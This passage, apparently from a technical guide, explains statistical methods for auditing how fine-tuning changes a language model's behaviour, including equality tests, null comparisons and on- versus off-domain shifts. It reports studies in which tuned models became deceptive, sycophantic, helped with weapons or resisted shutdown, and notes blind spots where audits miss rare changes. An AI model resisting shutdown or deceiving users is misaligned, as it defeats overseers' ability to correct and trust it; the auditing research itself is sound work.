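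Estimating specificity this precisely takes many labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the correction separately to each side of a comparison and concluded that 48 labeled examples per side were too few for a precise corrected figure. Even if all 48 were harmless and the judge got every one right, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%. In one of the study's comparisons, changing 7 of 600 labels would have erased the difference. The correction also assumes that the judge errs at the same rate on the labeled sample as on the rest of the data. An audit should therefore draw the sample from the held-out pairs and label both models' answers, since a judge may misread one model's style more often than the other's.

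For the harmful-advice hypothesis, reading all 17 pairs is quicker and more informative than any correction, because a reader can see what the user asked and whether the advice is dangerous or just blunt. This catches false alarms but not any harmful answers that the judge missed, which would be among the other 483 pairs. The tuned model's answers average 68 tokens, so all 500 come to roughly 25,000 words, which one person could read in an afternoon.

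## Separating real change from random variation

Even if the judge reads every answer correctly, an audit can report a difference that fine-tuning did not cause, because two sets of answers differ even when the same model wrote both. Some of this variation is random and favors neither set in the long run, so its effect shrinks as the auditor collects more response pairs. Other variation is systematic, for instance when one of two servers adds an instruction to every prompt. Adding held-out prompts does not remove this variation, just as it does not remove a judge's systematic errors, so the auditor has to prevent it by running both models in the same way.

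### Why one model gives different answers

Sampling causes most of the random variation. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the randomness from sampling, but answers can still vary. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so the sum of three numbers can depend on which two the machine adds first. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that the order of additions depends on the type of GPU, the software, and how many requests the server processes together. It cites an experiment in which Qwen3-235B answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different answers.

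Rounding changes a token only when two candidates are almost equally probable, but the model then chooses every later token based on the altered text. If each token had a 0.5% chance of changing, a 300-token answer would come out identical only 22% of the time. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 100 prompts at temperature 0 and compared the answers with those from commercial services offering the same models. The answers never matched exactly. Rounding is still fairly harmless in a behavioral diff, because it doesn't shift answers in any consistent direction and usually adds little to the variation from sampling.

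Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, is a systematic change, but its effect on ordinary answers can be very small. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four models to tell the full-precision version from 8-bit ones. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than guessing, whereas earlier work with the same kind of classifier told different models apart about 98% of the time. The effect can be larger on harder tasks. In the same study, Llama-3-8B scored 20.4% on a mathematics benchmark at full precision and 15.2% in an 8-bit version. An audit that compared a quantized tuned model with a full-precision base model might find a real increase in mathematical mistakes and wrongly attribute it to the fine-tuning.

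Chat templates are easier to overlook. A template adds text around the user's message before the model reads it, including markers for who is speaking and sometimes a default system prompt. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, found that the default template for Llama 3.1 in a widely used software library inserts the current date, so the model reads a different prompt each day. They noticed this because the prompt token counts on their own machines differed from those that commercial services reported. The counts matched with the older Llama 3 template. An auditor can make the same comparison with little effort.

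Software faults can also look like a change in the model. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks and kept the model from choosing the most probable tokens. As a result, some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. If a bug like this affected only one of the two models in an audit, its effects would probably appear in the diff as side effects of fine-tuning.

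### The same model from five providers

Karvonen and colleagues measured how much these factors matter. In November 2025 they sent 2,000 prompts at temperature 0 to five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. They then ran each answer through their own 16-bit copy of the model as a reference. For every token, they recorded how much higher the reference rated its own top choice than the token the provider had returned. This gap is zero when the two tokens match. They also measured the gap for local copies that they had quantized in known ways, which gave them a scale for interpreting the providers' results.

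Groq's score fell between those of the 16-bit copy and a copy with a lightly quantized memory cache, consistent with what Groq advertised. Silicon Flow's score was close to that of an 8-bit copy, which also matched its description. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. The researchers found that Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap. They caution that a high score indicates a different setup and does not directly measure quality.

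An auditor who gets the base model from one provider and the tuned model from another is comparing two setups as well as two models. Running both models on the same hardware, with the same software, precision and template, avoids this. When the auditor can't control the setup, comparing the base model with itself across setups can at least show how much the setup contributes to the differences.

### Comparing the base model with itself

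For a null comparison, the auditor collects a second answer from the base model to every prompt, labels one set "base" and the other "tuned", and then runs every step exactly as in the real audit. Any hypothesis left at the end is false, because both sets came from the same model. If the real audit ends with 40 hypotheses and null comparisons end with four on average, roughly four of the 40 could be due to chance.

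This estimate is rough because the extracting model has to list differences even when there are no consistent ones. In a null comparison, it may list many trivial differences that it would skip in a real audit, where it has larger ones to report. The two runs could therefore produce different numbers of groups, and so different numbers of false hypotheses. A single null comparison is also noisy. If it produces two hypotheses, the long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7, so the auditor should repeat the comparison several times.

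The null comparison measures only the kinds of variation the auditor includes. Two sets of answers from one server differ because of sampling and rounding. If the tuned model will run on a different server from the base model, the auditor should collect a set of base-model answers from each server and compare them. Any hypotheses from that comparison, such as a difference in formatting, would probably come from the servers.

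Instead of running a full null comparison, the auditor can reuse the results of the real audit. For each response pair, the auditor flips a coin and, on heads, swaps the labels "base" and "tuned" on everything extracted from that pair. The groups stay the same, but any true association between a behavior and a model disappears. Repeating this 1,000 times takes almost no compute because no model has to write or read anything again. However, this method can't detect a bias in the extraction step. If the extracting model tends to call whichever answer it reads first "more formal", and the base model's answer always comes first, the coin flips would cancel this bias and the false difference would look real. A full null comparison with the same fixed order would preserve the bias and reveal that the hypothesis is false.

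### How often the 65% rule passes by chance

Kempf and colleagues keep a group of differences only if at least 65% of them name the same model. A null comparison can show how often this rule keeps a group by chance. In an unbiased group, each difference is equally likely to name either model, so the chance that the group is kept is the chance that fair coin tosses come up at least 65% heads or at least 65% tails.

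| Entries in the group | Entries needed for 65% | Chance that an unbiased group passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 100% |
| 5 | 4 | 38% |
| 10 | 7 | 34% |
| 20 | 13 | 26% |
| 50 | 33 | 3% |
| 100 | 65 | 0.4% |

*Calculated from the binomial distribution, assuming independent entries.*

A group of three always passes, because one model must have at least two of the three entries. The rule reliably screens out random variation only in groups of about 50 or more. In an audit with 100 unbiased groups of ten, about 34 would pass by chance and become hypotheses.

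The entries are also unlikely to be fully independent. The extracting model may list two related differences for one pair, such as "is more detailed" and "gives more examples", and would normally attribute both to the same model. If a group of 50 entries contained two such entries from each of 25 pairs, its chance of passing would rise from 3% to about 11%. Counting each pair once per group would avoid the problem.

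A stricter rule would reduce false hypotheses but also remove real ones. Requiring nine of ten entries to agree lowers an unbiased group's chance of passing to about 2%. But suppose a real behavior favors the tuned model in 71% of cases, about the accuracy of the made-up facts in the Qwen audit. A group of ten entries about that behavior would pass the 65% rule 68% of the time and the stricter rule only 17%. The lenient rule is therefore reasonable for an early step if a test on held-out prompts follows. At a 5% threshold, that test would reduce the 34 false hypotheses to about two, and a correction for multiple tests would usually remove those too.

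### Testing whether two sets of answers have one source

A two-sample test is a more direct way to check whether two models differ, and it doesn't require hypotheses about their behavior. It takes two sets of data and estimates how unlikely their differences would be if both sets came from the same distribution. Gao and colleagues adapted such a test to language models so that users could check whether a commercial service runs the model it advertises.

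Their test measures the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar answers are within each set and between the sets:

MMD = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here *x* and *x′* are two answers from one model, and *y* and *y′* are two answers from the other, all to the same prompt. The function *k*, called a kernel, scores the similarity of two texts. If both models have the same distribution of answers, then answers from different models are on average as similar as answers from the same model, and the MMD is zero.

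Suppose both models answer a question with "yes" or "no", and *k* is 1 if two answers match and 0 otherwise. The base model says "yes" 90% of the time and the tuned model 60%. Two base answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two tuned answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and a base answer matches a tuned answer with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18.

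The choice of kernel matters a great deal for longer answers. A kernel that counts only identical answers can in principle detect any difference, but it would need an enormous number of samples because two long answers are almost never identical. Gao and colleagues had the most success with a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two texts have the same token. This kernel compares only how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss some differences. For example, it can't distinguish a model that answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability from one that answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability.

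To get a p-value, the researchers drew two fresh samples from the reference model 1,000 times and calculated the MMD between them each time. The p-value is the share of these simulated values that are at least as large as the observed one. This null comparison produces a number instead of a list of hypotheses. When new samples are too expensive, the auditor can shuffle the existing answers between the two sets and recalculate the MMD, though this may make the test less sensitive.

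The sensitivity of a test is its power, the probability that it detects a difference that exists. Gao and colleagues measured power by having models continue 25 short Wikipedia extracts in five languages, with up to 50 tokens per answer. With ten answers per prompt on average, the median power was 77.4% across several kinds of change, including quantization and watermarking (hidden statistical patterns that identify a text as machine-written). The median hides large differences between models:

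| Model | 4-bit version | 8-bit version | Unchanged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 6% |

*Share of tests that reported a difference from the full-precision model, from Gao and colleagues.*

The last column shows false alarms, which should occur about 5% of the time at the threshold used. The test's detection rate was hardly higher than that for the 8-bit versions of Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B. Cai and colleagues also found power below 20% for smaller quantized models. A "no difference" result is therefore weak evidence unless the auditor knows the test's power for a change of the relevant size. The MMD test scored perfectly on the 8-bit Llama-3 70B, even though the classifiers could not recognize 8-bit answers, because it pooled 250 answers from each model, enough for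 very small differences to add up, while the classifiers had to identify single answers.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, each a Llama model served by one of nine providers. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of the model that Meta had published. Eleven failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed on every set of prompts, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Azure's, DeepInfra's and Together's endpoints passed on every set. The paper discloses that one of the researchers is a co-founder of Together.

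DeepInfra's results show how much depends on the choice of reference. DeepInfra passed in 2024, when Gao and colleagues deliberately used the older Llama 3 template for Llama 3.1 because it matched what the services did. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues found that DeepInfra diverged from their reference and identified the older template as a likely cause. DeepInfra may also have changed its service between the two tests, but the different references could account for much of the disagreement.

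Later tests get more information from each answer by using a local copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues describe a rank-based test from 2025 that takes one answer per prompt from the service, ranks its probability against those of about 100 local answers, and checks whether the ranks are as random as they would be if the two models were the same. They report that this test also has trouble recognizing 8-bit versions. Their own method can recognize them within a few thousand tokens, but it needs the model's weights.

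### A test that can stop early

Gao and colleagues' test assumes that the auditor decides how many answers to collect before looking at the result. If the auditor instead runs the test after every batch and stops at the first significant p-value, each test is another chance for a false alarm. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that allows the auditor to look at the result after every batch. It needs a function that scores each answer from 0 to 1 on one behavior, such as toxicity.

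The test works like a series of bets against the claim that the two models behave the same. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1. For each prompt, both models answer, the scoring function gives the base model's answer a score *b* and the tuned model's answer a score *b′*, and the bettor's wealth is multiplied by

S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

The function φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts which scores are typical of each model. Its values lie between −½ and ½, so wealth never becomes negative. The tolerance ε is zero in the strictest version of the test.

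For example, suppose φ assigns 0.2 to harmless answers and −0.2 to toxic ones. If the base model's answer is harmless and the tuned model's is toxic, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by 1.4. In the opposite case it is multiplied by 0.6, and if both answers are alike it stays the same. If the two models behave identically, both mixed cases are equally likely and the average factor is 1, so the bettor can't expect to profit in the long run. Training φ only on earlier prompts ensures that the bet is set before the outcome is known.

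The test stops and reports a change when wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable rate of false alarms, so a 5% rate means a wealth of 20. By Ville's inequality, if the bettor can't expect to profit, the chance that their wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many prompts the auditor uses. If the two models' answers differed in toxicity on 10% of prompts, and the tuned model's answer was the toxic one in 80% of those cases, the bettor in the example would typically need about 180 prompts to reach 20.

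Richter and colleagues also ran the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard two-sample test, after every batch to show how repeated testing raises the rate of false alarms. In 72 comparisons of models with themselves, it raised four false alarms and their betting test raised one. These counts are too small to prove much, so the mathematical guarantee is the better reason to prefer the betting test.

### Toxicity and translation

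In the main experiment, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3, Gemma and Mistral chat models on unsafe answers and saved ten versions of each during training. The models then continued prompts designed to provoke toxic language, and Perspective API, a tool that estimates how many readers would consider a text toxic, scored the results. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected a change in even the Llama-3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. It gave false alarms less than 5% of the time when comparing the original models with themselves.

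To make the test ignore small changes, the auditor sets ε above zero. Dividing by e^ε reduces the bettor's wealth a little on every prompt, so the wealth grows only if the difference between the models is large enough to outweigh this loss. This difference, called the neural net distance, is the largest average gap between φ(b) and φ(b′) that any network of the chosen kind could produce. In the example above, a tolerance of 0.0038 would raise the typical number of prompts needed from about 180 to about 230. With a tolerance of 0.076, the bettor's wealth would shrink and the test would almost never report a change.

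Those two values come from the researchers' second toxicity experiment. The lower is the distance between Llama-3 and the same model with different sampling settings, and the higher is the distance between Llama-3 and a version someone had fine-tuned to refuse less. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3 on five mixtures of ordinary language tasks. All five versions became more toxic, and the test detected all of them at low tolerances but none at the highest. The most toxic version, trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, was more toxic than the model that refused less. The stereotype examples may have contributed, so that mixture was not clearly unrelated to toxicity.

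For translation, the researchers set the tolerance to the distance between Llama-3-8B with simple prompts and the same model with examples in the prompt, which was 0.0072. The test distinguished Llama-3-8B from Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that translated much better, after only 100 samples in nearly all runs. With Llama-3-70B, adding examples to the prompt improved translation so much that the tolerance rose to 0.0604, over eight times as high. The test then found no difference between this model and the larger Aya-23-35B, although Aya's average translation score was about 50% higher. The test worked as designed in both cases, but the auditor's choice of tolerance determined the second result.

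### Why a strict test rejects any fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it almost always changes some of the probabilities of its answers. With enough answers, a test that can detect any such change will find a difference between the models, whether or not the difference matters. Even brief fine-tuning can produce a detectable change. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples at a low learning rate. After one pass through the data, or 42 training steps, their test detected the change on Wikipedia prompts more than half of the time, even when the training data was code.

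An auditor who already knows that a developer fine-tuned a model learns almost nothing when a strict test rejects the hypothesis that it behaves identically to its base model. Such a test is more useful before the audit begins, for confirming that copies of the base model on two servers behave alike. To learn something about the tuned model, the auditor needs a tolerance, a control model or a description of the change.

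A tolerance should correspond to a change that the auditor would accept. Karvonen and colleagues suggest making such a change deliberately, for example by raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, and using the resulting shift as the limit. This is simpler than collecting every acceptable setup, but someone still has to decide what is acceptable. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B in a second, equally legitimate software library, its answers differed from the reference about as much as those of a version with a quantized memory cache. They left that library out of their main baseline and noted that users must decide whether such differences are noise.

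A tolerance on an average is also risky when the behavior is rare. Suppose a tuned model gave extremely toxic answers to 3.4% of prompts, the frequency of harmful advice in the Qwen audit, and otherwise behaved exactly like its base. Because φ stays between −½ and ½, the neural net distance would be below 0.034, less than half of the highest tolerance in the toxicity experiment, so the test would accept the model. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed to find highly isolated changes. An auditor should set a much lower tolerance for dangerous behavior than for style. With this test, that means testing each behavior separately and correcting for the number of tests.

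A control model, fine-tuned in the same way on harmless data, shows which changes any fine-tuning would cause. It is particularly useful for judging whether a change outside the training domain is a warning sign.

Describing the change lets people judge whether it matters, which a distance can't do. Hypotheses need a tolerance too, but it is easier to choose because its units are familiar. If two copies of the base model differ by up to one percentage point in how often they use tables, a 13-point difference between the base and tuned models clearly needs an explanation and a 1.5-point one doesn't.

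A list of hypotheses can also be empty when the models do differ, as it was when Pope and colleagues ran the Harry Potter model on their Persona prompts. An equality test on the same answers would help an auditor interpret an empty list. If the test finds that the two models' answers are much further apart than those of two copies of the base model, the pipeline has probably missed a difference, and the auditor should read more of the answers or change how the pipeline groups them.

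## Changes inside and outside the training domain

A real difference between two models may be intended. If a courier company fine-tunes a model to answer delivery inquiries in two sentences, shorter answers about parcels are expected, but shorter answers about chest pain might be a problem. An auditor therefore needs to know whether a change extends beyond the subject of the fine-tuning data. Only a change that does can be a sign of emergent misalignment.

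### Sorting prompts and answers by subject

A prompt is on-domain if it falls within the subject matter of the fine-tuning data, and off-domain if it does not. The content of an answer is on-domain or off-domain in the same way, and the two don't always match. Suppose a home-improvement chain fine-tunes a chat model on repair advice from contractors, and nobody notices that much of the advice is dangerous. The tuned model could then give harmful answers in four ways:

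| Prompt | Harmful answer | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I replace a light switch? | Leave the power on while you work | On-domain | On-domain |
| Who should pay for our broken fence? | Threaten your neighbor until he pays | On-domain | Off-domain |
| What can I give my sister for her birthday? | A metal lamp you have rewired without a ground | Off-domain | On-domain |
| A colleague got the promotion I wanted. What now? | Spread a rumor that she takes bribes | Off-domain | Off-domain |

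*Invented examples.*

Under the definition in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, only the last answer counts as emergent misalignment. The lamp answer repeats trained advice in the wrong context. Customers would still want to know about it, but a broad change in the model's behavior isn't needed to explain it. The threat against the neighbor also falls outside the definition, because it came in response to a prompt about a fence. An auditor should still investigate it, since nothing in the repair data would explain it.

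When a dataset has no single subject, it makes more sense to treat the trained behavior as the domain. For example, the benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* includes one dataset that trains models to make up facts and another that trains them to agree with users, and both cover many everyday topics. The benchmark leaves the trained behavior out of its score for emergent misalignment and reports it separately, as a check that the training worked.

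### Calculating the shift and the gap

The shift is the rate of a behavior in the tuned model minus its rate in the base model, on the same prompts. The gap compares the shifts in the two domains:

shift = tuned rate − base rate

gap = on-domain shift − off-domain shift

Suppose the auditor of the home-repair model uses 1,000 prompts, a fifth of them about repairs, and a judge counts the harmful answers.

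| Prompts | Harmful answers, base model | Harmful answers, tuned model | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 on-domain | 2 (1%) | 120 (60%) | 59 points |
| 800 off-domain | 4 (0.5%) | 32 (4%) | 3.5 points |
| All 1,000 | 6 (0.6%) | 152 (15.2%) | 14.6 points |

*An invented example.*

From the base model to the fine-tuned model, the rate of harmful answers rose 55.5 percentage points more on repair questions than on off-domain prompts. Repair questions are a fifth of the prompts but account for 118 of the 146 additional harmful answers, about four fifths of the pooled increase.

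The pooled figure depends heavily on the auditor's choice of prompts. If only 5% of the prompts were about repairs, the same two models would show a pooled shift of 6.3 points instead of 14.6, and about half of that shift would come from repair prompts. A tuned model whose harmful answers rose by 14.6 points on every subject would have the same pooled shift as the home-repair model, but no gap between repair prompts and other prompts. That model would be far more worrying, because the increase would not be specific to repairs.

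A model with a large gap can still be unsafe outside its domain. In the example, off-domain harm is eight times as common after fine-tuning. If users asked 10,000 off-domain questions a day, the fine-tuned model would give about 350 more harmful answers than the base model. The gap measures how concentrated the change is, so the auditor should always report it with the off-domain shift.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports shifts in a different unit, as a share of the room left for the behavior to increase:

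normalized shift = (tuned rate − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

A value of 1 means that the tuned model shows the behavior every time. Normalizing barely changes the figures for a rare behavior, so the off-domain shift in the example would still be about 0.035, but it has a much larger effect for common behaviors. Gemma-4-31B, one of the tested models, gave deceptive answers to about 70% of the benchmark's deception questions before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the rate by 12.3 percentage points on average, but the normalized shift is 0.425. Readers who don't know the base rate could easily mistake that for an increase of 42.5 points, so the paper also reports the base rates and the plain differences.

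On-domain and off-domain shifts can also change independently. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested this by removing weights from a model. They collected answers that a model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful dataset gave to prompts from that dataset. They scored how much each weight contributed to these answers and zeroed the weights that mattered for the answers but not for ordinary tasks. When they fine-tuned the pruned model, it still learned the narrow behavior but showed less misalignment outside the domain. An auditor who compared the pruned and unpruned versions only on prompts from the domain could have missed the improvement.

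### Excluding prompts by subject

The simplest way to separate the domains is to label the prompts before looking at any answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* sorts its test items into 15 categories: automotive, career, code, culture, education, finance, health, history, legal, math, politics, science, security, sports and other. GPT-5 chooses the category from the prompt. When its stated confidence is below 0.6, the researchers run it five times and take the most common label. They also review all the labels by hand.

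If a model's fine-tuning data belongs to a category, the benchmark excludes every item in that category, for the tuned model and its base alike. It gives no score for a behavior with fewer than 100 remaining items. The number of items this removes varies widely:

| Fine-tuning data | Items kept | Behaviors without a score |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 98.4% | None |
| Incorrect science answers | 85.9% | Help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons |
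| Malicious answers on many subjects | 52.1% | Made-up facts, sycophancy, help with weapons |

*Selected figures from Not All Misalignment Is Alike.*

For datasets that cover many subjects, the benchmark excludes a whole category if even one training example falls in it. Only three of the 4,681 examples of malicious answers are about cars, so every question about cars is excluded. This makes it unlikely that on-domain behavior will be mistaken for emergent misalignment, but it also leaves fewer questions that could reveal a side effect, and some behaviors are not measured at all.

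The borders between categories also matter. The labeling instructions put every request for code under "code", even if its purpose is hacking, and reserve "security" for advice that involves no code. For a model fine-tuned on insecure code, 38 questions labeled "security" therefore stay among the 349 remaining questions about dangerous content, although many people would consider computer security part of the same subject as insecure code. An auditor can find out how much such borderline cases matter by counting the neighboring category, here "security", as part of the training domain and recalculating the gap.

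Excluding prompts does not remove on-domain content, like the rewired lamp, from the answers to the remaining prompts. The benchmark partly avoids this problem by using a separate scoring guide for each behavior. A judge looking for demographic stereotypes wouldn't count a stray piece of insecure code, but a judge asked only whether an answer is harmful would.

### Classifying answers and revising the judge's instructions

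The auditor can also label answers. For each answer that the judge marks as harmful, a language model classifies the harmful content as inside or outside the subject of the training data. Suppose 12 of the 32 harmful off-domain answers in the example are bad repair advice, and none of the base model's four are. Excluding those 12 answers reduces the off-domain shift from 3.5 points to 2. The classifier's input, like the judge's, shouldn't show which model wrote each answer.

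This takes little work, because the classifier reads only 36 answers. A person should probably read them too, since some will be hard to classify. If a user says he is bored and the model suggests rewiring the fuse box, the answer is about home repair, but it could also reflect a general disregard for safety.

The third option is to build the distinction into the judge's instructions. The auditor describes the fine-tuning data to the judge and tells it not to count the model doing the task it was trained on, or using the trained style or format where it doesn't belong. A model fine-tuned on fiction might answer a serious question about scuba diving with an absurd story, and one fine-tuned on database queries might answer it with a query. An ordinary judge may call both answers misaligned because they could endanger the diver. A judge with the revised instructions should flag only answers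 that suggest a broader change in how the model treats people.

Revised instructions need only one call to the judge per answer, but their effect is harder to check than a list of excluded prompts. Style and content also overlap, so if a model trained to write in capital letters starts insulting users, a judge told to ignore the capitals might ignore the insults too. The auditor can run the judge with both the original and the revised instructions and read the answers where the verdicts differ.

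All three methods can still count incompetence as misalignment. A tuned model that has lost its knowledge of how electrical outlets work will give dangerous advice about them, even if nothing else about its behavior has changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* therefore tests the models' knowledge, arithmetic and ability to follow instructions before and after fine-tuning, and flags a rise in misalignment if average performance also falls by more than five percentage points. The model with the largest rise in misalignment, Ministral-3-14B, fell by 6.7 points, so lost ability may explain part of its misalignment score.

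Fine-tuning can also reduce a model's ability outside the training domain. Training on incorrect legal advice lowered scores on a multiple-choice test of science knowledge by 10.6 points on average. A misalignment score alone would not show this side effect.

### How far a change spreads

Some fine-tuning changes behavior on many unrelated subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets that earlier work had linked to emergent misalignment, producing 104 tuned models. The normalized shift, averaged over eight behaviors and all 13 datasets, ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. The behaviors mostly rose together. Once differences between datasets were removed, a single factor explained 77.5% of the variation among the tuned models. Deception and help with weapons followed this common pattern least.

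The result for Qwen3.8-27B doesn't necessarily mean that the model is resistant. The researchers fine-tuned all the models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. In Qwen3.8-27B, LoRA reached the part that combines information across tokens in only 16 of the 64 layers, so the training may have affected this model less.

Even a broad change can leave some behavior almost unaffected. On the benchmark's sycophancy questions, the fine-tuned models were more likely than their base models to adapt their political answers to the user's stated views (an average normalized shift of 0.248), but hardly more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" (0.005). An auditor who tested sycophancy only with the "Are you sure?" questions would have missed the change in the political answers.

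Other changes affect only a few subjects related to the training data. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on answers that were appropriate in their own setting but would be harmful in a related one. One dataset involved choosing animals by sex, which is normal in breeding but would be discrimination in hiring. Another encouraged researchers to share data, and the related test asked about the privacy of people's data. The third described dangerous feats, such as animals jumping off cliffs, and the related test asked about human safety. Each dataset had 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions.

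| Test questions | Before fine-tuning | After animal breeding data | After data-sharing data | After dangerous feats data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6% | **34.4%** | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Privacy | 1.0% | 3.8% | **11.9%** | 4.0% |
| Physical safety | 6.9% | 6.3% | 6.7% | **18.3%** |
| Eight standard questions for emergent misalignment | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

*Misaligned answers from Qwen3-4B, from Bakman and colleagues. Bold marks the test related to the training data.*

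Gender equality is related to the training subject but distinct from it, so the rise in misaligned answers about it is off-domain, even though it is narrow. The gap would be negative, because the tuned model's answers about breeding should stay appropriate while the off-domain shift is as large as 34 points on one subject. An auditor who expects the worst problems inside the training domain would examine the wrong subjects.

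Averaging over all off-domain prompts would also hide the change. If 1% of an auditor's off-domain prompts concerned gender equality, a 34-point rise on those prompts would add only about 0.3 points to the overall off-domain rate. The standard questions for emergent misalignment did not reveal the change either. Rates in ordinary use would probably be lower than those in the table, because Bakman and colleagues had a language model write each test question as a counterpart to a training example, then made the questions more challenging. Rewording the privacy questions to share fewer words with the training data reduced the misalignment but did not eliminate it.

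Knowing which subject is affected helps a developer fix the problem. Bakman and colleagues found that mixing up to 4,000 general safety examples into the 1,000 data-sharing examples did not reliably reduce the misaligned answers about privacy, but mixing in appropriate answers from the affected subject did.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, measured shifts in 213 models that other people had fine-tuned for their own purposes and shared on the website Hugging Face. The training tasks were not necessarily related to safety. They tested each model on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as violence and cybercrime. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more harmful compliance. The shift in a category is the fine-tuned model's average score minus its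 base model's average.

Unlike a single total, a breakdown by category shows which protections have weakened. Whether a category falls inside the training domain depends on the model. A rise in the cybercrime score means something different for a model fine-tuned on security research than for one fine-tuned on recipes, so an auditor has to interpret the breakdown in light of what each model was fine-tuned on.

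### Side effects that the training data does not reveal

Auditors could check the fine-tuning data instead of comparing the models if reading the data were enough to predict its side effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested this on thousands of datasets, each with about 150 prompts and answers. Its automated pipeline searched for datasets that look ordinary but cause one of eight behaviors, including resisting shutdown, recommending self-harm, threatening the user and answering as if living in the 19th century.

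The pipeline fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on each candidate dataset. A judge then scored how clearly the tuned model's answers to 75 to 96 test prompts showed the behavior. Most of these prompts did not mention the behavior. A dataset passed only if the tuned model scored above the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the base model's score and at least three answers showed the behavior. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 passed.

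This threshold removes datasets that only seem to cause a behavior the base model already had, but it accounts for random variation only in the base model's score. If the tuned model's score is equally noisy, a dataset with no effect would pass about 8% of the time. The search also favors candidates that scored well by chance. Some of the 6,575 are therefore probably false positives, and Ye and colleagues found that some datasets did not cause the same behavior when they repeated the fine-tuning. They also note that the effects are often modest.

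Most of the effects in the small model also appeared in other models. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five other models on every dataset, 72% of the datasets significantly raised the behavior in all five. Among the most surprising datasets, the share was 53%, which suggests that the effects that are hardest to predict also depend more on the model.

Twenty-five machine-learning researchers then read nine datasets each and guessed which of the eight behaviors each dataset caused. One of the nine was an attention check that openly contained the behavior, and four people failed it. The other 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets.

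| | Random guess | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named any behavior that the dataset caused | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Named the behavior that the search had targeted | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

*Share of correct predictions, from Ye and colleagues.*

Training on most datasets caused several behaviors, so a random guess would be right half of the time on the first measure. Resistance to shutdown was the most common behavior, appearing after training on 67% of the datasets. Someone who always guessed it would therefore have been right about as often as the researchers were. Much of the language model's advantage on this measure also came from naming resistance to shutdown when it missed the targeted behavior, so its 57% accuracy on the targeted behavior is better evidence that it could predict specific effects.

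Reading the data is therefore a poor substitute for comparing the models, especially for human readers. The datasets are small and synthetic, so the results may not carry over to the much larger ones that companies use. However, Ye and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic involving a commercial model. A dataset for teaching business skills to Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest, although the data looked ordinary and unrelated to honesty. The problem was discovered only after deployment, and Anthropic used the finding to improve the training of Claude Opus 4.8.

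Comparing the models would not have caught all of these effects either. One dataset in the collection consists of answers to everyday questions, but the model tuned on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. A behavioral diff would reveal this only if some of its prompts criticized the model. Datasets like this have no clear subject, which makes it hard to say what counts as off-domain. The auditor can instead check whether the training answers show the behavior. If none contain repeated apologies, the apologies are a side effect whatever the subject of the prompt.

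### Diffing each domain separately

An auditor can measure on-domain and off-domain shifts by labeling each prompt's domain and running Kempf and colleagues' behavioral diffing pipeline separately on each group. Breaking down the final scores by domain is easier but works less well, because the pipeline can lose off-domain changes before it produces any hypotheses.

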